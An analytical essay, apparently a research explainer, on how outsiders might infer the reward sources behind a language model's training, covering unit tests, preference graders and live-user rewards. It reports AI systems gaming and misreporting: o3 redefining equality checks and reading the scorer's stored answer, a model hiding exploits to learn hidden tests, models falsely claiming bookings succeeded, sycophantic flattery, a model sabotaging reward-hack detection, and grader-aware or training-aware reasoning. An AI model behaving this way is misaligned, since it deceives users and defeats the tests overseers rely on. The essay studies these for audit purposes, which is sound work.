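| Live-use reward | Avoiding or hiding whatever users might punish | Experiments with simulated users, plus Cursor's account |
| Real-world outcome reward | Tactics that improve only the measured result | Conjecture |

The evidence is strongest for rewards based on unit tests, because Khursheed, Morris and Roger showed that a small model trained on exploitable tests cheats far more often on new tasks. In the online shop example, the sign of such training would be the patch with hard-coded tax amounts.

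Confident guessing follows from the way most answers earn points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains by guessing whenever

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring has no penalty for a wrong answer ($c = 0$), so a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75 percent. This doesn't show that released models guess because of how they were scored, since pretraining text may contain few admissions of ignorance, which could have the same effect.

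*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found flattery in language models, with some evidence that training on human preferences contributes to it. The explanations for padding and invented experiences are only guesses. A grader with a list of twelve points rewards a model for mentioning all twelve, whether or not the reader needs them, but human reviewers may also prefer longer answers. A grader that sees only text can't check a model's claims about what it did, which might explain why o3 sometimes invented experiences, such as something it had done over the weekend.

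Cursor's two reward hacks, broken tool calls and needless questions, are the clearest examples of a production model avoiding what its reward penalized. There is no comparable public example for rewards based on real-world outcomes. Hypothetically, a model rewarded for reducing a shop's refund claims might make the refund form harder to find.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains each GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then runs RL with rewards from several sources. These rewards cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that how much each reward counts shapes the result, but it doesn't publish the weighting.

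The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included the added reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings, as well as better use of feedback, memory and fresher data.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch. The small group of users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers had doubts, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk and was doing related research, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company launched the model based on the users' positive reactions. Its A/B tests include thumbs ratings, so this one partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to raise.

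The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation. OpenAI says this mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

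OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned thumbs ratings only as a regular part of training. The second, dated May 2, disclosed the added reward and suggested that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases.

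If that account is right, the cause was a change in the proportions of the different rewards. A reward from live use could have had this effect even if it was only a small part of the mix.

One of OpenAI's remedies was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might reduce flattery, because people can later regret advice they enjoyed at the time. It would also make the reward depend on later outcomes, which is relevant to the argument about long-run goals.

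### Could outsiders have named the source?

At the time, some outsiders suspected the system prompt instead. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to roundups by the commentators Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick, which included a change in the system prompt that may have caused the behavior. This was a reasonable guess, and the behavior softened after OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night, which seemed to support it. But a new prompt can soften behavior that the old one didn't cause.

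Suppose an outsider had ruled out the prompt and was choosing between an added live-use reward and a changed preference reward. Suppose also, using invented figures, that models become noticeably more flattering after 30 percent of updates that add a live-use reward and 15 percent of updates that change the preference reward. The likelihood ratio is then 2 in favor of live use. But if changes to preference rewards were three times as common to begin with, the odds after seeing the flattery would be 2 to 3, or a 40 percent chance of live use, and the outsider would still have wrongly favored the preference reward.

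So from behavior alone, outsiders could reasonably have concluded that some reward for approval had gained influence, but probably not that the approval came from ChatGPT's users. Even OpenAI, with its training records, could say only that several changes had probably combined to cause the behavior.

### Experiments with known rewards

Williams and colleagues tested how rewards from users' ratings can affect a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, mostly played by another copy of Llama, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model with an algorithm that needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, like a thumbs rating. The scenarios covered therapy-like chats, bookings, advice on harmful choices and political questions, with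 about 128,000 different openings.

In the booking scenarios, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. Training taught the model to claim the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. The last tactic resembles Composer's needless questions, because in both cases the model avoided an action that might have earned a bad score.

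In the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues also described some users as gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Only the gullible users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when they made up just 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them from context and encouraged harmful behavior only with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced its harmful behavior.

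This is good evidence that exploitable ratings can cause these habits, since the model rarely showed most of them before training. It is weaker evidence about how often real products develop them, because the users were simulated and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice scenarios were unrealistic.

Among studies of unit-test rewards, the closest to production is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it with RL in real Anthropic coding environments that were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse elsewhere. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking about 12 percent of the time. Preventing the cheating prevented the wider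 misconduct. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also prevented the wider misconduct, although the model still cheated.

In that last comparison, the environments and the cheating were the same, but whether the model misbehaved more generally depended on how the instructions described the cheating. An outsider who found no general misconduct therefore couldn't conclude that the developer's tests had been sound. OpenAI's o3 may be an example. OpenAI ran two of the Anthropic study's evaluations on an o3 checkpoint and found no misaligned behavior, even though the released o3 often cheated on coding tasks.

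Of the 2026 studies, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* comes closest to working backward from a model's behavior to how it was rewarded. In it, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then tried to tell from each version's behavior which party it had been trained to please.

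To do this, they wrote thousands of synthetic documents about the parties' tastes. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second set reversed the preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the two copies wrote. On short Python tasks, the difference always showed which party the model had learned to please. An earlier design, with documents about only one party at a time, had failed because the models generalized that party's tastes to the other party.

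The same method worked on models that other researchers had trained. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also tested checkpoints taken from part of o3's RL run, before any safety training. In one scenario, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

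| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and their results suggest that it grew during o3's RL. An outsider could use their method to test whether a model favors what its grader rewards over what its users want. The method doesn't identify the grader, because a model could learn to satisfy a unit test or a rubric in the same way. It also requires training the model further, which many developers of closed models don't allow.

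### Reward hacking in released models

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the tasks it is given. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate above 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring function there. The same training produced both rates, so a difference in cheating rates between two models tested on different tasks would not show that they were rewarded differently.

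The type of cheating is more informative than the rate. When METR asked for a fast program, o3 found the scorer's already calculated answer in the computer's memory and returned it. In another run, it redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. These tactics make sense only against an automatic check, because a paid reviewer reading the code would probably object. On a third task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training. A habit that doesn't help with the current task is especially good evidence about training, since the task can't explain it.

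On one task, telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect on how often it cheated. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when METR said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. After one of these plans, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. Ignorance of the rules is therefore unlikely to explain the cheating, and a trained habit is more plausible.

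But a model's common habit doesn't mean its developer often rewarded it. OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking across the training environments in the part of o3's RL that it studied. It may have missed some, or o3 may have learned to cheat in another part of its training. Even rare successes can have a large effect under GRPO.

The evidence from later models is mixed. In June 2026, METR detected its highest rate yet for a public model in GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the model's tactics was to hide exploits in intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests contained. This tactic helps only if a model can submit repeatedly and get some feedback, which hints that GPT-5.6 Sol was trained in environments that allow this. METR cautions that prompts can also affect the rate, and OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication.

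In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. The developers could have repaired their tests, penalized the cheating they detected, or switched to different rewards, but only the last would change the mix of reward sources. METR warned in 2025 that penalties can teach a model to cheat more subtly, so outsiders would also need to check whether detection had kept up.

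### What reasoning about a grader can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about how a grader will score them. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this kind of reasoning increased during o3's RL. It increased even in scenarios where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

These passages may be only the model's guesses about how it is graded. In one scenario about falsifying logs, an o3 checkpoint wrote that another language model might judge its answer, that software might classify the text, and that the score might depend on certain keywords. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, the same checkpoint wrote that there might be hidden tests. An outsider could quote the two passages as evidence for different reward sources. OpenAI also found cases in which the model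 recognized a test but was wrong about what the test rewarded.

A model's vocabulary is also unreliable evidence of how it was rewarded. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for nearly anything related to safety tests.

Frequent reasoning about graders is reasonable evidence that a model has had a lot of RL with scores it could anticipate. Its guesses about the grader are evidence of what kind was used only when they don't fit the task. If a model regularly reasoned about hidden unit tests while writing a wedding speech, the habit could plausibly come from training with closed verifiers, whereas the task itself would explain the same reasoning during code repair.

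The absence of such reasoning proves little. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Written examples are also rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed them in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal coding conversations, and at that rate an outsider would need around 100,000 conversations to find ten. Developers of closed models also tend to hide the full reasoning, so for o3, METR had to send OpenAI a classifier, which OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past queries before sharing 25 examples.

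In October 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considers how its actions might change later models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it may reason that training could reinforce a bad action taken now and make similar actions more likely. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the scenarios where it appeared did not mention training or future models.

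A model that schemes to protect its goals from training has to think about what training will do to it, and GLM-5.3 sometimes thinks about this without being prompted. In the published examples, it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

Outsiders can infer very little about Z.ai's reward mix from this finding. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during RL, which could have developed whether the graders were tests, rubrics or reviewers. GLM-5.3's reasoning also includes the possibility that developers will use its outputs as examples for another model to imitate, which involves no reward. Its pretraining data may have included AI safety texts that discuss this kind of reasoning.

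### Other causes of the same habits

A model can pick up habits from another model when it is trained on that model's answers. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions written by o3-mini, so a habit produced by OpenAI's rewards could have passed to Microsoft's model without Microsoft rewarding it. OpenAI also uses answers from existing models in the first stage of its updates. If two developers' models share an odd habit, copying may explain it, so the habit alone doesn't show that the developers use the same reward.

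Text about AI can change a model's behavior too. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of the late o3 checkpoint on synthetic documents that described what graders and other parties wanted, not how models behaved. The documents came with no reward, yet the copies' rates of broken promises ranged from 9 to 87 percent. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of this text, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. But the researchers had deliberately concentrated the claims in it, so ordinary web pages about graders probably have a weaker effect.

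A habit can also spread because it happens to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple simulated policy with GRPO and varied the correlation between an unrewarded trait and good actions. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Suppose four of eight attempts at the tax bug begin with a numbered plan. Three of those four pass the tests, and so does one of the others. Every pass gets an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, so attempts with a plan average +0.5 and attempts without one average −0.5. Training would make numbered plans more common, even though the tests don't check for them. An outsider might wrongly conclude that a model grader with a rubric for clear presentation had rewarded the plans.

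Developers can distinguish these causes more easily than outsiders can, because they can see which attempts earned reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Outsiders could learn a lot from such measurements if developers published them.

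Later training can remove a habit without removing its cause. OpenAI compared a late o3 checkpoint, from before safety training, with the released model:

| Scenario | Reasoning about oversight or grading, before | After | Misaligned actions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Failing a test on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third scenario, the impossible coding task, the rate of this reasoning barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the large improvement on the log task came from the model acting well for good reasons or from it no longer writing down its thoughts about the grader. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a related problem. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made their model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. An outsider who tested the model only in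 chat would have missed the clearest sign that it had been trained on exploitable tests.

### A test battery for successive versions

Comparing versions of one model avoids some of these problems, because successive versions often share much of their training. An outsider should run the same prompts on each version through an API, with the same tools and settings and without the consumer app's system prompt. Each test needs a control where the habit would bring no benefit.

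| Habit | Test | Control | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased code | The model can read incomplete tests | The model can't see the tests | Patches that pass those tests but fail a fuller set |
| Confident guessing | Questions about invented people | Matching questions about real people | Answers with made-up facts |
| Flattery | The user claims to have written a weak essay | The user credits a stranger | Answers that praise the essay |
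| Padding | Questions that need two sentences | Questions that need a page | Answers with sections that experts find useless |
| Avoiding punishment | A tool fails out of the user's sight | The user can see the failure | Answers that hide the failure |

The quantity to compare is the change in the gap between test and control, in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \left[L(p_{\text{test}}) - L(p_{\text{control}})\right]_{\text{new}} - \left[L(p_{\text{test}}) - L(p_{\text{control}})\right]_{\text{old}}$$

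Suppose the old version hid 10 percent of the failures users couldn't see and 4 percent of those they could, and the new version hides 20 percent and 5 percent, respectively. $\Delta$ is then about 0.58. If the model had become less honest in general, the two rates would have risen more evenly and $\Delta$ would have been smaller.

Detecting changes in rare habits requires large samples. At the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300 attempts per version, while a rise from 30 to 40 percent takes about 350. These figures cover only the test condition, and comparing it with a control takes more. Testing needs fewer attempts on tasks where the habit is already common, such as coding tasks with a visible scoring function. If five habits are tested independently, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will appear to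 change by luck, so a 1 percent threshold would be safer.

The tester should use two ways of detecting cheating. METR compared a language-model monitor with a manual review of unusually high scores on one set of runs. The monitor found four cheating runs and the review found three, including two that the monitor also found. If the two methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, one more than the five distinct runs they found.

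The simulated users also need different personalities. If a model encourages harm in 90 percent of its conversations with vulnerable people, and they make up 2 percent of users, the overall rate is only 1.8 percent. Running the flattery and avoidance tests separately for dependent and independent users would reveal the difference.

One shortcut is to tell the model in the prompt that its grader wants one thing and its users another. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognized it and submitted the code that users supposedly preferred. A good result might therefore show only that the model guessed what the tester wanted.

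Daily runs of the flattery test in ChatGPT during the GPT-4o update would probably have shown a rise in flattery on April 24 or 25, a partial fall after Sunday's prompt change and a further fall after the rollback. If the same prompts had also produced more flattery through an API without the hidden instructions, an outsider could have attributed the change to the model's weights before OpenAI did. The outsider would still have needed OpenAI's disclosure to trace the change to thumbs ratings instead of paid reviewers.

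## What can output statistics and open weights add?

An outsider with enough access can measure how often a model succeeds over hundreds of attempts, compare its weights before and after training, or try to infer the reward from its outputs. All three methods need the model as it was before RL, which developers of closed models seldom offer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that without this earlier version, nobody can separate the effect of post-training from the other differences between closed models. Its main tests therefore use Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, open models whose developers published the weights after each stage of training.

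| Method | Access it requires |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Many outputs from both models, on tasks with an automatic check |
| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Many outputs from both models on the same prompts |

### Repeated sampling

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

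$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model's benchmark score is its average over all the tasks. Suppose a base model (the model before RL) succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts at each of two tasks. After RL, it succeeds 90 percent of the time at one and never at the other.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 36% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.95% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 50.0% |
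| 16 | 97.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model when each gets one attempt. With four or more attempts, the base model scores higher, because extra attempts can't help the trained model on tasks it always fails.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same crossover in real models. It compares open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL with closed verifiers on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

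Yue and colleagues conclude that RL mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. A model given hundreds of attempts could reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The trained models' less varied output didn't fully explain the result either, because sampling from them more randomly didn't close the gap with the base models.

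Other researchers disagree about how general the crossover is. Liu and colleagues argued in their ProRL paper (May 2025) that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. Their model trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions, whereas one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested trained for 832 steps. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) supported the earlier view that RL constrains models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reported higher scores at both $k = 1$ and $k = 256$ for models from three families. Its method finds problems near the limit of the model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher and then applies RL. The teacher may account for much of the gain at $k = 256$, since Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored above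 its base model at every $k$.

A crossover is therefore reasonable evidence that a model was trained with RL, but a model without one may still have been. The curves can also help an outsider tell RL from imitation of a stronger model.

Output statistics and open weights provide very little information about the reward source. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and found nearly the same gap, 42.6 to 43.9 points, between each trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. But they used closed verifiers throughout, so the results don't show whether preference rewards would produce different pass@k curves. The measure also requires a way to mark each attempt right or wrong. An outsider who wanted to apply it to wedding speeches would first have to choose a judge, and the curve would depend partly on that choice.

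Running 256 attempts at each of 500 problems takes 128,000 attempts per model. The compute required is manageable for a small model but considerable for a large one.

### Comparing the weights

If a developer publishes the weights from before and after RL, an outsider can count how many changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL left 68.5 to 96.0 percent of the weights unchanged across a range of open models. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, typically left 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

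They counted direct preference optimization (DPO) as a form of RL. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without scoring new attempts.

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL with automatic checks | 86.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | RL with GRPO | 68.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Imitation of its own correct answers | 91.2% |
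| Zephyr 7B | DPO on answers unlike its own | 7.7% |

The last two rows show why the count can't prove that RL took place. Mukherjee and colleagues think the number of weights changed depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles what the model would already generate. In RL, the model generates the training text, so small adjustments are enough. Training a model to imitate its own best answers has the same effect, while DPO on unfamiliar answers changes nearly all the weights.

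The count is no better at separating reward sources. R1-Zero learned from automatic checks and Tülu 3 8B from preferences, yet their figures are less than five points apart. The two Tülu models used the same method, but their figures differ by almost 14 points.

Numerical precision explains part of the pattern. Developers usually run and publish models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates that a change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight to register. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical RL step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 13 steps in the same direction. In the paper's experiments, each step computed changes to about 99 percent of the weights,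 but about 99 percent of the stored values stayed the same. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up over many steps.

The share of weights that appear unchanged also depends on how researchers count them. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a tiny weight could double and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test suited to bfloat16 and found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after RL, still far more than after most supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, which makes each step larger, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged no longer did. A developer could therefore change the count a great deal without changing the rewards.

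Zhu and colleagues think precision is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes also land in similar places from run to run. They compared five models that had started from the same weights and trained on different data with different RL methods. In one layer, 55 to 60 percent of the positions changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. When they scrambled the internal arrangement of selected layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. So where the changes land depends heavily on the starting model. They found the same general pattern in models trained on preferences and in agents trained to search the web or repair software, so the pattern is a poor guide to the reward.

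Random variation between training runs can hide the effects of RL. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a small Qwen model by which features tended to be active together, measuring the distance between versions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs of the same supervised fine-tuning that differed only in their random starting point were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Both were clearly further from the base model, at 0.057 to 0.062. DPO was borderline. After light GRPO training, the model had learned its task but was no further from its base than repeated runs were from each other. A long RL run at a frontier developer might leave a clearer mark, but an outsider with a single released model has no repeated runs to compare it with.

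Some published signatures of RL need the same caution. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the weight changes from RL as nearly full-rank, meaning they extend in almost every independent direction available. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that pure noise reaches 99.6 percent of full rank on a simple count of this kind and supervised fine-tuning reaches 97 percent, so a high rank on such a count is not by itself evidence of RL.

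### Working backward to the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a model's behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. The standard theory assumes that RL fully optimized the reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. The two models' probabilities of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ are then related by

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

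Here $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$R(x,a) - R(x,b) = \beta \left[ \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)} \right]$$

Suppose training raises the chance of a real repair to the tax bug from 10 to 40 percent and lowers the chance of the hard-coded patch from 10 to 5 percent. The difference in reward is then $\beta \ln 8$, or about $2.1\beta$. The outsider learns that training favored the repair, but can't calculate the actual scores without knowing $\beta$. The outsider also can't tell whether this prompt earned more reward than another, since $Z(x)$ varies between prompts.

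In experiments with known rewards, this kind of reconstruction works fairly well. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic. The rewards they recovered distinguished toxic sentences from harmless ones with 84 and 89 percent accuracy. *IR³* used a 7-billion-parameter model and five reward models, and its reconstructions ranked answers much as the originals did, with an average rank correlation of 0.865 (1 is perfect agreement). Its method needs only samples from the two models, though accuracy kept improving up to about 50,000 pairs of answers. It also identified the features that had inflated the scores, such as padding and needless caveats, but this required a set of known examples of reward hacking.

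These are good results for recovering what a reward favored, but all of the rewards were learned models, and none came from a unit test or live users. Production training also departs from the theory, since developers use several rewards in succession and may drop the penalty.

Even a perfect reconstruction could still leave the reward source unclear, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a model is trained with GRPO, and two of its eight attempts at the tax bug are real repairs. A unit test gives the repairs 1 and the failures 0. A model grader gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Customers keep the repairs and delete the failures, which the developer scores as 1 and −1. GRPO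 turns all three sets of scores into the same advantages, +1.73 for each repair and −0.58 for each failure. The weights therefore change in exactly the same way, and no later analysis of the model could show which source supplied the scores.

Outsiders can tell candidate reward sources apart only on prompts where those sources would reward different answers. For example, a test might pass a hard-coded patch that a customer would delete.

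Joselowitz and colleagues encountered this ambiguity. Eight of the rewards they recovered performed about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) handles this by estimating a probability distribution over rewards, which narrows as evidence accumulates. The method can then flag prompts on which the plausible rewards disagree. But it considers only rewards of one simple mathematical form, so a narrow distribution may mean only that one candidate of that form fits best.

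Inverse RL would be interesting to try on Cursor's live training loop. An outsider could collect Composer's answers to the same prompts each day and try to infer from the changes between checkpoints what the training had rewarded.

### The hidden-objective exercise

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They first taught a model about invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that were only described in its training data. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

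The exercise is weak evidence about how much the extra access helped, because the second group had only one team. The three successes are also weak evidence of what outsiders could achieve with weights alone, because outsiders almost never get a frontier model's training data.

The exercise also shows that a model's objective can differ from its reward source. The teams correctly found that the model's objective was to score highly with reward models that had odd preferences, but those preferences were fictional. An investigator who inferred that a reward model that favored chocolate had scored the model's answers would have been wrong.

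*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark of 56 models with implanted behaviors. Its automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the target, which suggests that ordinary access can sometimes reveal a lot. Success depended heavily on the training method. Models that had learned a behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Marks and colleagues relied partly on synthetic documents, so their model may have been easier to audit than most.

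### Can these methods identify the reward source?

No published study appears to have tested whether outsiders can use a model's outputs or weights to distinguish verifier, preference and user rewards. In the closest work, Højmark and colleagues tested which party a model had learned to please, but their test can't identify the type of grader.

Open models with separate preference and verifier stages offer some indirect evidence, which isn't encouraging for identifying reward sources from outputs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B's recall across its training stages. Failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after the final stage, which used closed verifiers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 had picked up from its example answers. Some grew stronger in the later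 stages and others weaker, with no clear pattern.

Outsiders with the weights may have more success identifying the tasks. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) trains a copy of the model to reproduce a suspected item and measures how easily the copy learns to do so. On competition mathematics problems planted in post-training, the method ranked a used problem above an unused one 85.9 percent of the time. Problems used in RL may be harder to detect. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) planted 64 problems among 640 used for RL with a closed verifier, and they left a far weaker trace than they did in supervised fine-tuning. Finding a problem with a known answer in the training set would make a closed verifier more likely, but the developer could also have used the problem as an example to imitate.

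Researchers could test directly whether auditors can identify reward sources with a small open model. They could train 15 copies of the model on the same tasks, five rewarded by unit tests, five by reviewers' preferences and five by users' reactions, and ask auditors to name the reward source for each copy. Random guessing would get about five right, and would get nine or more right only about 3 percent of the time.

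## How should the signals be combined?

An outsider can combine weak signals by multiplying their likelihood ratios. This works only if the hypothesis is specific enough to be proven false and signals with a common cause aren't counted as independent. Two indirect signals can raise an initial estimate of 30 percent to about two-thirds, but a plain technical statement from the developer can outweigh a dozen such signals.

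### Turning the question into hypotheses

The question "Is training shifting toward open-world signals?" is too vague to check, because two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether they amount to a shift. A checkable hypothesis specifies a developer, an event or threshold, and a deadline.

| Developer | Hypothesis | Deadline | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Live-use rewards drive more than 10% of RL updates in its next flagship | December 31, 2027 | A published breakdown or an auditor's finding |
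| OpenAI | It changes its answer about training on interactions with GPT-6 Astra from no to yes | June 30, 2027 | The EU public summary |
| SpaceXAI | It confirms that Grok Build users' reactions supplied rewards for a Grok model | June 30, 2027 | A technical account |
| Anthropic | It confirms a live-use reward for any Claude model | December 31, 2027 | A system card, technical post or amended prospectus |
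| Google DeepMind | It confirms that physical experiments supplied RL rewards for a language model | December 31, 2027 | A technical report |

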